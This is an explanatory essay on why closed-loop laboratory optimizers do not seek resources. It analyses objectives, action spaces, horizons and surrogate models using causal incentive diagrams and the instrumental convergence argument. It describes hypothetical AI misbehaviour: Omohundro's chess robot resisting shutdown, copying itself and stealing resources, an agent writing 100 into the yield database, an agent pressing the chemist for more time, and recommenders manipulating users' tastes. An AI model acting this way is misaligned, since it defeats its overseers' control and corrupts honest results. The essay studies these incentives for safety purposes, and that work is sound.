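# Why closed-loop laboratories do not acquire resources: fixed objectives, restricted actions, short horizons and limited models

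## How a closed-loop laboratory chooses its next experiment

A closed-loop laboratory is a set of automated instruments connected to an algorithm that uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one. The algorithm sends settings to the instruments, which run the experiment, measure the outcome and send the measurement back. Chemists and materials scientists also call this a self-driving laboratory. They use it to raise the yield of a reaction or find a better catalyst in far fewer trials than a search by hand. *Bridging Innovation and Efficiency* (Formica, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several such campaigns. Ada, a robot that makes thin films for solar cells, ran two campaigns of 35 experiments, each in under 30 hours, and both reached similar optima. A platform at ETH Zurich searched more than 20 million possible catalyst formulations by making and testing 144 of them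 in six weeks.

These loops are strong optimizers, and they are often short of equipment. Formica and colleagues note that the chemical analysis of a few hundred samples can take longer than making them, which leaves the robots idle. A chemist in that position would ask for another analyser or a second reactor, but the loops never try to obtain one. This seems odd because many theorists of AI risk expect strong optimizers with almost any goal to find equipment, money and computing power useful, a thesis they call instrumental convergence. Following the loop through a single cycle shows why that expectation fails here.

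### One turn of Bayesian optimization

Many of these laboratories choose their experiments by Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings in few trials. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) divides it into six steps. The laboratory first collects some initial data. The software fits a surrogate model, a probabilistic model that predicts the outcomes of experiments not yet run. It then scores every candidate experiment with a formula called the acquisition function, which estimates how much would be gained by running it. The software picks the candidate with the highest score, the machines run it, and the software adds the result to the data and fits the model again. The cycle repeats until the results stop improving or reach a preset target.

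For example, a chemist might use a flow reactor, which pumps reagents through a narrow heated tube, to get the highest yield from one reaction. The chemist can vary the solvent (4 choices), the temperature (6 choices, from 40 to 140 °C in steps of 20) and the amount of catalyst (4 choices). That makes 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 possible conditions, but there are only enough reagents for 20 runs. Yield is the objective, the measured quantity the loop is meant to raise. Each condition is a short list of settings, called a parameter vector. The 96 vectors together are the action space, which is everything the algorithm can output.

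Real searches are often larger but of the same kind. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes a palladium-catalysed reaction with 1,728 possible conditions that vary in solvent, ligand, base, temperature and concentration. The chemist Abigail Doyle's group turned that search into a computer game so that human experts could play against its optimizer.

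The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For each of the 96 conditions, it gives a predicted yield μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It calculates both by assuming that nearby conditions should give similar yields. A function called the kernel turns the distance between two conditions into a correlation between their yields, so each measurement moves the predictions for nearby conditions towards the measured yield.

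A single measurement is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that before any experiment the model expects a yield of 40%, give or take 15, at every temperature. The reactor then runs one condition at 80 °C and the yield is 62%. With a common choice of kernel, the correlation between two temperatures a distance d apart is r = exp(−d²/2l²), where the length scale l says how far one has to move before the results have little to do with each other. Let l be 40 °C, and ignore measurement noise. The new prediction is then 40 + r(62 − 40), and its standard deviation is 15√(1 − r²). At 100 °C, with the same solvent and catalyst, r is 0.88, so the model predicts 59.4 with a standard deviation of 7.1. At 140 °C r is only 0.32, and the prediction is 47.1 with a standard deviation of 14.2. With more measurements the arithmetic needs matrices, but the pattern holds: confident predictions near the data,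 and wide error bars away from it. (Solvents have no natural distance from one another. Doyle's group got round this by describing each one through properties computed from quantum chemistry.)

The acquisition function turns these pairs of numbers into a choice. The textbook one is expected improvement. Call the best yield so far f*. If a new run beats f*, the improvement is the difference, and if it falls short, the improvement is zero. Expected improvement is the average of that quantity over everything the model considers possible. To compute it, write the unknown yield as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal random number. The run beats the record only when Z is larger than −z, with z = (μ − f*)/σ, and averaging the excess over those values of Z gives

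EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and φ(z) is its height at z. A higher prediction or a larger uncertainty raises the score.

Say that after several runs the best yield is still 62, and two untested conditions stand out.

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield μ | 60 | 63 |
| Standard deviation σ | 10 | 2 |
| z | −0.2 | 0.5 |
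| Chance of beating 62 | 42% | 69% |
| Average gain if it does | 7.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Expected improvement | 3.07 | 1.40 |

The loop runs A, though a cautious chemist might well run B, which has the better prediction and will probably set a new record. A's predicted yield is below the current best, but if A does beat the current best, it will do so by more than B would. The formula gives no penalty for a run that falls short, beyond the lost chance to run something else.

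The software now sends A's three settings to the pumps and the heater, and a detector measures the product and returns one number. If that number is 71, the record rises to 71 and B's score falls below a ten-thousandth of a point, unless the new fit also changes the prediction for B. If it is 55, the record stays at 62 and B may well be next. The loop repeats these steps until it has used all 20 runs.

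Expected improvement depends only on what the run being considered might yield, not on how many runs remain, although some laboratory loops plan several steps ahead. Other acquisition functions weigh the prediction μ and the uncertainty σ differently. An upper confidence bound, for example, adds a multiple of σ to μ. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a campaign that used this function to grow carbon nanotubes under four adjustable conditions and found recipes for fast growth within about 100 experiments.

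### Adam, Eve and the price of an experiment

Some closed loops choose experiments on other principles, and one of the earliest took the price of each experiment into account. In the early 2000s Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth in Wales began to build machines called robot scientists, which test hypotheses as well as tune settings. The first worked on yeast. Yeast with a deleted gene may stop growing until it is fed the right nutrient, and the nutrients that restore growth are a clue to which enzyme the gene encodes. The software held a list of hypotheses about the gene's enzyme, each with a probability, and had to choose the feeding experiments that would eliminate all but the correct one at the lowest total cost.

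Solving that problem exactly takes too much computation, so *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) uses an approximation. The expected cost of an experiment is its own price, plus the average price of the remaining experiments multiplied by a rough estimate of how many more the robot will need. That estimate comes from the probabilities of the hypotheses that would survive each possible result. For example, if there are four equally likely hypotheses and the remaining experiments cost 100 on average, a nutrient that costs 10 and separates one hypothesis from the other three has an expected cost of 10 + ¾ × 100 × 2 = 160. The ¾ is the chance that three hypotheses survive, which counts as two further experiments. A nutrient that costs 53 and splits the hypotheses two against two has an expected cost of 53 + 100 × 1 = 153, so the robot chooses it despite its higher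 price.

The prices of 10 and 53 are the relative costs of two nutrients in the first real test, described in Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*. The most expensive nutrient cost 9,375. With eight yeast strains and nine nutrients, used alone or in pairs, the robot had 360 possible experiments. It could run one experiment on each of four strains every 48 hours, so running them all would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds would be enough for most of the strains, so the researchers set that as the limit. According to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), the cost-counting rule cut costs 3-fold compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment and 100-fold compared with choosing at random, and it was competitive with human performance.

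This robot was very short of capacity. Its formula included money only as the cost of each experiment, and no experiment on the list would bring money in or make the next one faster. People bought the additional capacity. King and colleagues spent over six months specifying a new £450,000 system, which was meant to raise output from about 200 growth measurements a day to more than 100,000.

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes a new system, Adam, which had a freezer of yeast strains, three liquid handlers, three incubators and three robot arms, and could start over a thousand experiments a day. The researchers used it to study "orphan" enzymes, whose reactions biologists believe occur in yeast but whose genes they have not identified. Adam's software formed 20 hypotheses about 13 of these enzymes and found statistically significant support for 12 that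 had no previous evidence in its records. Six of the 20 already had strong support in published literature that Adam's database had missed, and the researchers treated those as a check on the method. The campaign took 6.6 million measurements, and the hardware needed a technician only to add supplies and remove waste.

For these discoveries, Adam chose experiments in a simpler way than its semi-automated predecessor had. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, the software looked for nutrients within two reaction steps of the enzyme in question, checked which were in stock, and laid out plates with 24 repeats of each combination. The predecessor ran the experiments that took cost into account, and Adam later repeated them with slightly better results.

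Adam's software concluded, probably wrongly, that a certain gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase. The results for all 11 nutrients it tested fitted that conclusion, but the gene has a known role in regulating other proteins, which could explain the same growth pattern. More experiments of the same sort would not have helped. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains that Adam's model of yeast could not represent that kind of regulation, so the software never generated the rival explanation.

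Eve, the second robot, looks for drugs and is much closer to the flow-reactor example. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes three modes. Eve first tests a random part of its library of about 14,400 compounds, and can test more than 10,000 a day. It then retests the promising ones at several doses. In the third mode, it fits a regression that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, and tests compounds that combine high predicted activity with high uncertainty. The regression is mathematically a Gaussian process with a simple kernel, so this is the same loop as in the flow reactor, except that Eve chooses compounds instead of reactor settings and tests them in batches instead of one at a time.

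Williams and colleagues tested whether the third mode saves money by replaying the recorded results of a full screen. They counted what the loop would have saved by leaving compounds untested, then subtracted the cost of missed hits and extra cycles. For one malaria target, testing between a third and a half of the library was cheapest. Eve's ordinary screening also found a candidate, the cancer compound TNP-470, which blocked an enzyme of a malaria parasite at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version.

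Eve had no machine for making new compounds, the normal next step in drug design, so its builders let it pick untested compounds from its existing library. In an earlier plan, Sparkes and colleagues expected Eve to suggest commercially available compounds once it had worked through its own. This is about as close as either robot came to acquiring anything, and a person would presumably still have had to place the order.

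### A defined domain

King's 2026 survey, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts these machines into two lines of descent, self-driving laboratories and AI scientists. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments "within a defined experimental domain", usually to optimize something. An AI scientist also forms hypotheses, designs experiments to decide between them and revises its theories. King, who led both the Adam and Eve projects, makes Adam the ancestor of the AI scientists and Eve the ancestor of the self-driving laboratories. Wakabayashi and Otsuka, who come from materials research, instead cite ARES, a system that grows nanotubes, as an early example.

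King's scale of autonomy runs from 0 to 5, and closed-loop laboratories sit at level 3. The system chooses and runs experiments by itself, but people specify the objective, the available actions and the operating boundaries. At level 4, the system would frame its own subsidiary questions across a broad field, but people would still decide its resources. People stop directing the research altogether only at level 5. King lists recognizing when an existing instrument is inadequate among the abilities that higher levels will demand. On this account, most laboratory systems cannot yet recognize that one reactor is not enough. However, *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) showed that language-model agents have begun to set up and supervise closed-loop campaigns.

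The scale describes the confinement but does not explain it. People fix several things about a level 3 laboratory at once, and any of them might be why it never tries to acquire a second reactor.

The flow reactor's loop may not acquire resources because of its objective. It raises only the yield of one reaction, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka stress that Bayesian optimization can only optimize the quantity it receives. Owning more equipment does not count as yield. But the limit might equally lie in the action space, since none of the 96 parameter vectors involves a purchase, and a loop with a far more ambitious objective would still have only those 96 options.

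Another possible explanation is the horizon, the number of future steps the algorithm considers when it chooses. Expected improvement considers only one step, but a second reactor would justify its cost only over many later runs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, note that many deployed loops come close to a bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses repeatedly among fixed options and no choice changes what later ones offer. The last possible explanation is the surrogate model, which relates solvent, temperature and catalyst to yield. It has no variable for reactors, budgets or the people who control them, much as Adam's model had none for the regulation that misled it.

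An ordinary closed-loop laboratory has all four restrictions at once, so watching one run cannot show which of them matters. Finding out requires cases, real or imagined, in which only one restriction is loosened.

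## What an optimizer needs before it can acquire resources or cause side effects

The flow reactor's loop never orders a second reactor, and the reason might lie in its objective, its action space, its horizon or its surrogate model. A causal influence diagram, which draws a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects, helps to separate these explanations. A decision node stands for the optimizer's choice, a utility node for the quantity it tries to raise, and chance nodes for the other relevant variables. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, draw these as squares, diamonds and circles respectively. An arrow into a decision node shows information the optimizer has when it chooses.

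For a single run of the flow reactor, the decision is the parameter vector. Arrows lead from the earlier results to the decision, from the decision to the solvent, the temperature in the tube and the amount of catalyst, and from those three to the yield. Another arrow leads from the yield to the utility, which is the improvement on the best yield so far.

### Controlling something as a means

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to identify which variables an optimizer would control to raise its utility. Controlling a variable has to be both useful and possible. An earlier definition required only usefulness. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its moves could cause this.

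The newer definition rests on a swap. Let the optimizer make its best choice, and keep everything as that choice leaves it except for one variable, X. Give X the value it would have had under some other choice d, and call that value X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of choosing, the swap changes the expected utility:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Both averages take into account what the optimizer knows when it chooses. If the best condition runs at 100 °C, replacing the tube with one at 40 °C that has the same solvent and catalyst changes the yield, so the loop has an incentive to control the tube's temperature. Replacing the contents of the waste drum with those that another condition would have produced doesn't change the yield, so the loop has no incentive to control the waste.

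Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and from X to the utility. The theorem is most useful when there is no such path, because the diagram alone then rules out the incentive, whatever numbers are assigned to its arrows. When there is a path, the incentive may still be weak or absent.

For resource acquisition, X is the resource, so some available action must affect the resource, and more of the resource must raise the score. A third condition, not shown in the drawing, is that a real optimizer must find the optimal choices the theorem describes. It can do this if its model predicts the benefit, or if it tries the action and the score later reflects the gain. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about long-lived personal AI agents: an incentive that does not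 enter the agent's decision problem has no effect on what the agent does, however one describes the incentive.

The benefit of acquiring resources also has to arrive within the optimizer's horizon. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who lists the conditions under which an AI would seek power, gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to hack into other computers and use them.

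A small change of horizon can reverse an optimizer's choice. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) imagines a program that suggests five posts in a row to a reader, who leaves at the first one that does not appeal. The reader has a 50% chance of clicking on any cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but anyone who clicks on that panda post will click on every later one. If the program counts only the next click, cat posts are the better choice, with 0.5 expected clicks against 0.4. If it counts two posts, panda posts are better, with 0.8 against 0.75, and over all five they lead by 2.0 to 0.97. The reader's changed taste is a resource for the program because it brings extra clicks from the second post on.

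### Side effects need less

A side effect is a change in the world that the objective does not measure. An action can cause one by affecting a variable, even if that variable does not raise the score and the optimizer has found no connection between the two. The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes such changes. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may affect a variable X in the same way even when there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

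*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds the concept of an impact incentive, which does include side effects. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X further than some threshold from where a chosen baseline policy would have left it. A causal diagram allows this whenever X and the utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no arrow connects the two. The utility is downstream of the decision in any working optimizer, since otherwise there would be nothing to optimize, so the only remaining condition is a path from the decision to X.

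In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show that an optimizer can cause side effects even when it has no incentive to. They simulated a service that recommends articles to users, who grow fonder of whatever topics they see. In one version, they scored the recommender as if its choices could not change users' tastes, which removed any incentive to manipulate them. Tastes still drifted, though less than under ordinary training. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only where undirected actions are unlikely to do harm.

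Armstrong and Gorman object that if X and the utility are statistically related, the optimizer can learn to behave as though it were manipulating X on purpose. This could easily happen in a chemistry laboratory. If the solvents that give the best yields also make the most toxic waste, a loop that optimizes yield will produce toxic waste about as reliably as one built to produce it.

### Waste, reagents and a second reactor

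The flow reactor offers three candidates for X.

| Candidate X | Path from the settings to X | Path from X to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Waste stream | Present: solvent and catalyst end up in it | Missing: the objective counts only yield |
| Reagent budget | Present: every run uses some up | Missing: the horizon ends with the current run |
| Second reactor | Missing: no setting places an order | Missing: the horizon ends with the current run |

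The waste stream is a clear side effect. The loop changes it with every run, but the waste collected in the drum does not affect the yield.

The reagent budget is closer to a resource, because using less catalyst in one run leaves more for later and might allow a 21st run. Expected improvement does not include that benefit, so the loop uses up reagents without regard to what remains. If the utility were instead the best yield at the end of the campaign, a path would run from the settings through the remaining reagents to later yields, and saving catalyst could increase the utility. The campaign would then contain many decisions, but Carey shows that we can check each run's decision separately by treating the choices in all the other runs as chance nodes and looking for the path. If there is no path, no policy for the other runs can create an instrumental control incentive at this one.

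If there are reagents for only 20 runs, a second reactor would finish the campaign sooner but would not add a run. It would add runs if the chemist had the laboratory for only a week, enough time for 12 runs on one reactor, because two reactors could complete all 20. If the loop picked conditions at random, and their yields scattered independently around 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 12 would average about 64% and the best of 20 about 68%. The second reactor would therefore raise the best yield over the week by about four points on average, but it would not improve the yield of the current run.

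The objective doesn't reward owning a reactor, but owning one could still help meet the objective by allowing those extra runs. Factories are useful in the same indirect way to the paperclip-making machine in a well-known thought experiment. In the flow reactor, the horizon rather than the objective rules out this indirect route.

The surrogate model limits what the loop can find, but it does not remove any paths from the world, so it is not in the table. Because the model has no variable for any of the three candidates, the loop could not predict where the missing paths lead even if someone restored them.

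This analysis depends on a correct diagram, and Kenton and colleagues warn that modelling mistakes lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. The entry for the second reactor, for instance, holds only within one campaign. Over several years, a path runs from the settings through people to new equipment. Good results persuade a laboratory or a funder to buy more machines, and the success of the first yeast robot may have helped its builders get the much larger system that followed. The loop would then have acquired resources as a side effect, since its choices led to new equipment but were not made to obtain it.

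Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect also depends on which node is chosen as the utility. Carey discusses a program that uses Q-learning, which estimates the reward to expect from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward, the program has an incentive to control the future state that produces it, but if the node is the program's own estimate, its effect on the future state counts only as a side effect, although the physical system is the same. One could redraw the reactor diagram in the same way, with the expected-improvement score as the utility, and then even the yield would no longer count as a means. This would hide little, because the score estimates only what the current run will gain. The Q-learning estimate, however, includes reward that comes through the future state, so the redrawn diagram would hide the program's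 real tendency to shape that state.

### Changing one part at a time

We can test what a part of the loop contributes by changing it, holding the others fixed and checking whether the software can then acquire resources or cause side effects. Kenton and colleagues use a related test to recognize agents. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, and the cheese has a 90% chance of being in the right-hand one. If the experimenter lowers that chance to 10%, a mouse that knows about the change will go left instead, but a mouse that doesn't know has no reason to switch. Similarly, a test on a laboratory loop should change the part first and then let the software choose its experiments again.

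If the chemist removes the most toxic solvent from the list, the loop can no longer add it to the waste drum. If the chemist instead subtracts a penalty for waste from the yield, the loop will start to limit waste. Carey notes that such a penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the penalized variable, so waste would no longer be merely a side effect. A longer horizon does not change how the loop handles waste unless the waste somehow affects later runs.

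Suppose the chemist adds a 97th option, which orders a second reactor for immediate delivery, takes up one of the week's 12 slots and produces no yield. If the loop placed the order early, the two reactors could still complete all 20 runs. But the benefit would come only in later slots, so a loop that plans only one run ahead gains nothing by placing the order.

The loop might order a second reactor anyway, because its surrogate model has no information about what the order would do. If the programmer encodes the order as one more condition, unrelated to the rest, the model starts with the same prediction for it as for any untested condition, a yield of 40%, give or take 15 points. If the best yield so far is 62%, the order has an expected improvement of about 0.5 points. Once the better candidates have run out, the loop will order the reactor, record a yield of zero and not repeat the order.

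Farquhar and colleagues built a toy world in which a program can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short one for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person into a river and collects the 10. A program trained to ignore what it could gain by moving the person takes the long path. When the researchers made this program act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A test for resource acquisition therefore has to distinguish a resource that the optimizer obtains as a means to its objective from one that it gets by accident and then uses.

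Extending the horizon to the whole week, with only the original 96 options, does not produce an order either, and neither does adding a variable for reactors to the surrogate model. Each of the three changes fails on its own because the remaining restrictions still prevent a planned purchase, so these failures do not show that the restrictions are irrelevant.

We therefore also need to test each restriction alone, by keeping it and loosening the rest. The one-run horizon is enough to prevent a planned purchase, because even if the loop could order a reactor and predict everything it would do, the order would gain nothing in the current run. Restricting the loop to the 96 settings is also enough, if we ignore the possibility that it gets equipment through the people who buy it. The limited surrogate model prevents a planned purchase but not an accidental one, and trial and error over many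 campaigns might overcome this limit. The yield objective is not enough, because a loop with the option to order, a week's horizon and a good model of what a second reactor does would buy one for the extra four points. Since at least two parts of the ordinary loop are each sufficient to prevent a planned purchase, it makes little sense to single out one as the source of its safety.

### Limits on options and limits on aims

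In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of keeping an advanced AI safe into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains that it should work whatever the system's motivations are. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do. A summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists boxing and stunting among the book's forms of capability control. Boxing restricts how a system can interact with the outside world, much as the 96 settings do. Stunting limits its abilities or information, as the narrow surrogate model does. The yield objective belongs with motivation selection and is closest to what Bostrom calls domesticity, which limits the scope of a system's goals.

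In a causal influence diagram, boxing cuts the path from the decision to a variable X, while motivation selection usually cuts the path from X to the utility. Either cut removes the instrumental control incentive on X, but only boxing also prevents the decision from affecting X as a side effect. A closed-loop laboratory with a harmless objective can therefore still produce waste solvent. Motivation selection can reduce this waste if the designers anticipate it and account for it in the objective.

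Carlsmith makes nearly the same distinction, between option control and motivation control, and argues that writers on alignment pay too much attention to the extremes, such as a system one could trust with any option. Societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. The ordinary laboratory loop also combines both kinds of control, though its designers probably chose most of them for convenience.

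The horizon has features of both classes. Carlsmith counts it as part of a system's motivation because it determines which consequences the system optimizes for. But looking further ahead also takes more computation, so a short horizon may only reflect limited computing power. If so, a faster computer could lengthen it without anyone reconsidering the loop's purpose.

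## What a narrow, fixed objective rules out

A narrow objective is the obvious explanation for why a closed-loop laboratory does not acquire resources. But "narrow" can mean four different things, and an objective can be narrow in some of these senses without being narrow in all of them.

An objective may depend on only a few variables. Yield is one number, whereas a drug-discovery programme might score activity, solubility, toxicity and price together. An objective may also stay fixed, so the software scores the twentieth run by the same formula as the first. It may be bounded, as yield is, because no reaction can turn more than 100% of its starting material into product. It may be limited in time or place, so that nothing after a certain date or outside a certain laboratory counts. Expected improvement is an extreme case of a time limit, since it counts only the next run.

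The flow reactor's objective depends on a single number, never changes, and has both an upper bound and a deadline. The best-known argument about dangerous goals concerns a goal that shares the first two properties but has no upper bound or deadline.

### The paperclip argument

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning designers got the goal wrong, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, then set out the reasoning as two theses, one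 about goals and one about means. The combined argument has five premises.

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent agent could want nothing but paperclips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. For a wide range of final goals, more matter, energy, time and computing power make success more likely.
3. The agent has actions that would obtain these things, and it can plan far enough ahead to see how they would help.
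4. Judged by the agent's own goal, obtaining them costs less than they bring.
5. Nothing in the goal counts against harming the people who own or need them.

It follows that the agent will take the resources, and people are made of usable matter too.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same means serve most goals, and predicts that intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom finds misleading. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, objects that scenarios in which machines pursue these means project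 an "alpha-male psychology" onto them. But the argument does not require an appetite for dominance, since an agent with the goal of making paperclips would take metal because it can make paperclips from it.

The premise about cost is easier to doubt. Bostrom supports it by arguing that, with future technology, a single self-copying space probe could collect the resources of many star systems. He grants that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology or have rivals of similar power. This exception applies to a laboratory agent that has to pay catalogue prices.

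In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model what happens to things an agent's goal ignores. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a separate utility for the final state of each. An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility there is the same whatever happens. The paperclip maker is indifferent to the places where people live, and an agent that scores only yield is indifferent to the laboratory next door. The agent can still act in such a region to gain resources for use elsewhere. If a course of action there returns all the resources it uses and produces extra ones, the agent can add it to its plan without loss, and it gains whenever the extra resources allow something better in a region it does value.

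They also repeat an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers to search for a proof. Omohundro's own example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources so that it can play more chess.

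| Goal | Few variables | Unchanging | Bounded in value | Limited in time or place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| As many chess wins as possible | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The best yield by the end of the week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every goal in the table depends on few variables and never changes, so neither property can be what protects the laboratory. The chess example shows that the difference lies in what a system can do and what it can model. An ordinary chess program has the same goal as Omohundro's robot, but it can only output legal moves and search positions on the board. Omohundro assumes a system that acts in the world and can model the future effects of its actions. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his 2003 paper. He accepts that someone might build specialized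 superintelligences that think only about a restricted set of problems, and he warns only about general ones that make their own plans.

An unchanging goal can even add to the danger. The paperclip maker would resist any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. The flow reactor's objective, by contrast, stays fixed because none of the loop's 96 outputs can alter it.

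### The same objective with a purchasing account

Suppose the chemist gives the yield objective to an agent that can order equipment and write code. At the end of the week, the agent must name one of the 96 conditions, and its score is the true yield of that condition.

More reactors would help, up to a point. By the earlier estimate, a second reactor would raise the week's best yield by about four points, to 68%. With enough reagents, eight reactors could run all 96 conditions in the week's 12 slots, and on the same assumptions the best yield would average about 77%. If the measurements are exact, a ninth reactor adds nothing, because no conditions are left to test. But an agent that can write code could add intermediate temperatures or solvent mixtures to the list, and a ninth reactor would then be useful. The limit of eight reactors therefore comes from the list of conditions, which is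 part of the action space, not the objective.

Computing power matters less because scoring 96 conditions takes a fraction of a second. More computers would help only if the agent used them for something new, such as simulating the reaction to predict which conditions are worth running. Money is useful for what it buys. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) includes better sensors among the things a goal-driven system would seek, and a more precise detector would make the agent less likely to name the wrong condition.

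Influence over the chemist could be worth more to the agent than any of these. If the chemist decides when the campaign ends, persuading them to allow another week adds 12 runs per reactor. If the score depends only on what the agent has found by a fixed date, the extra week gains it nothing. A time limit therefore removes the incentive to seek an extension only if the agent cannot get the limit changed.

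### Why a cap does not end the incentive

A yield of 77% is well short of the 100% maximum, so the agent still has an incentive to increase it. Below the maximum, each extra percentage point is worth as much as it would be if yield had no cap.

Suppose instead that the chemist needs only a 90% yield. The agent scores 1 if the condition it names truly yields at least 90%, and 0 otherwise. One run of condition A has given a reading of 92%, and the detector's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. On that reading alone, the chance that A qualifies is about 84%. Condition B, still untested, has a 50% chance. If the agent names A now, its expected score is 0.84. If it first measures A precisely enough to settle the matter, it can name A when A qualifies and B when A does not:

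0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92

More runs, a better detector or a second laboratory to repeat the measurement would all move the agent towards 0.92. The gain shrinks as doubt about A shrinks, but it doesn't reach zero. Even if the chance that A falls short is one in a million, finding out for certain is still worth half a millionth of a point, so the agent has no reason to stop if its objective doesn't penalise additional runs.

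Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Checking is valuable only because the agent could correct a mistake. If it had only one available action, more measurement could not change its choice and would be worthless. Bostrom adds the condition that the agent gives up nothing it values for the resources and that no other action offers more. Even a slight loss would eventually outweigh the benefit of another check.

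Limiting a goal to one place does not remove the incentive to acquire resources either. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to collect resources from elsewhere, both to defend the planet and to run computers that work out how best to use the planet's own resources.

Time limits are better at ruling out resource acquisition. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. After the delivery, though, the agent might still gain by checking that the milk had arrived. If the goal is instead to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can affect the result.

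A cap has a different weakness if the objective is the number in the laboratory's database rather than the actual yield. An agent that can write code could enter 100 without doing any chemistry. Omohundro describes the same failure in a chess robot that increases its own count of wins. He proposes defining the goal by what should happen in the world, but then the agent is again uncertain whether it has met the goal and has a reason to check.

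### Bounded tasks and milder optimization

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the best case for relying on objectives. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that better optimization for a bounded task means tighter constraints, not looser ones. He also uses the orthogonality thesis to counter the paperclip argument. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a modest one that gives no reason to accumulate anything. Engineers ordinarily limit a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. One of his examples is a future system for studying cancer that performs experiments in particular laboratories. In an earlier talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described what AI systems do as services performed "in bounded time with bounded resources".

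For the reactor, suppose a point of yield is worth £1,000 and the objective subtracts whatever the agent spends. A second reactor that adds four points is then worth buying only if it costs less than £4,000, and a stronger optimizer will more reliably reject one that costs £20,000. The first yeast robot's formula already accounted for the cost of experiments in much this way. But this protection depends on the objective pricing every resource properly. A stronger optimizer will also be more likely to find an idle reactor in the laboratory next door that the agent can use for free.

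Drexler's second argument is that developers who optimize a component for one task will cut whatever the task does not need, so the component will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This fits the flow reactor, whose designers had no reason to include a model of budgets or suppliers. It fits less well where adapting a general system costs less than building a specialized one. Drexler also finds no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. A laboratory can impose two of his limits, on resources and on the scope of action, through capability control instead of the objective.

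Another approach is to choose an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Many laboratory campaigns already do this by stopping at a preset target. If the target is 70% and a run reaches it, another reactor would not help a loop that treats the reading as accurate.

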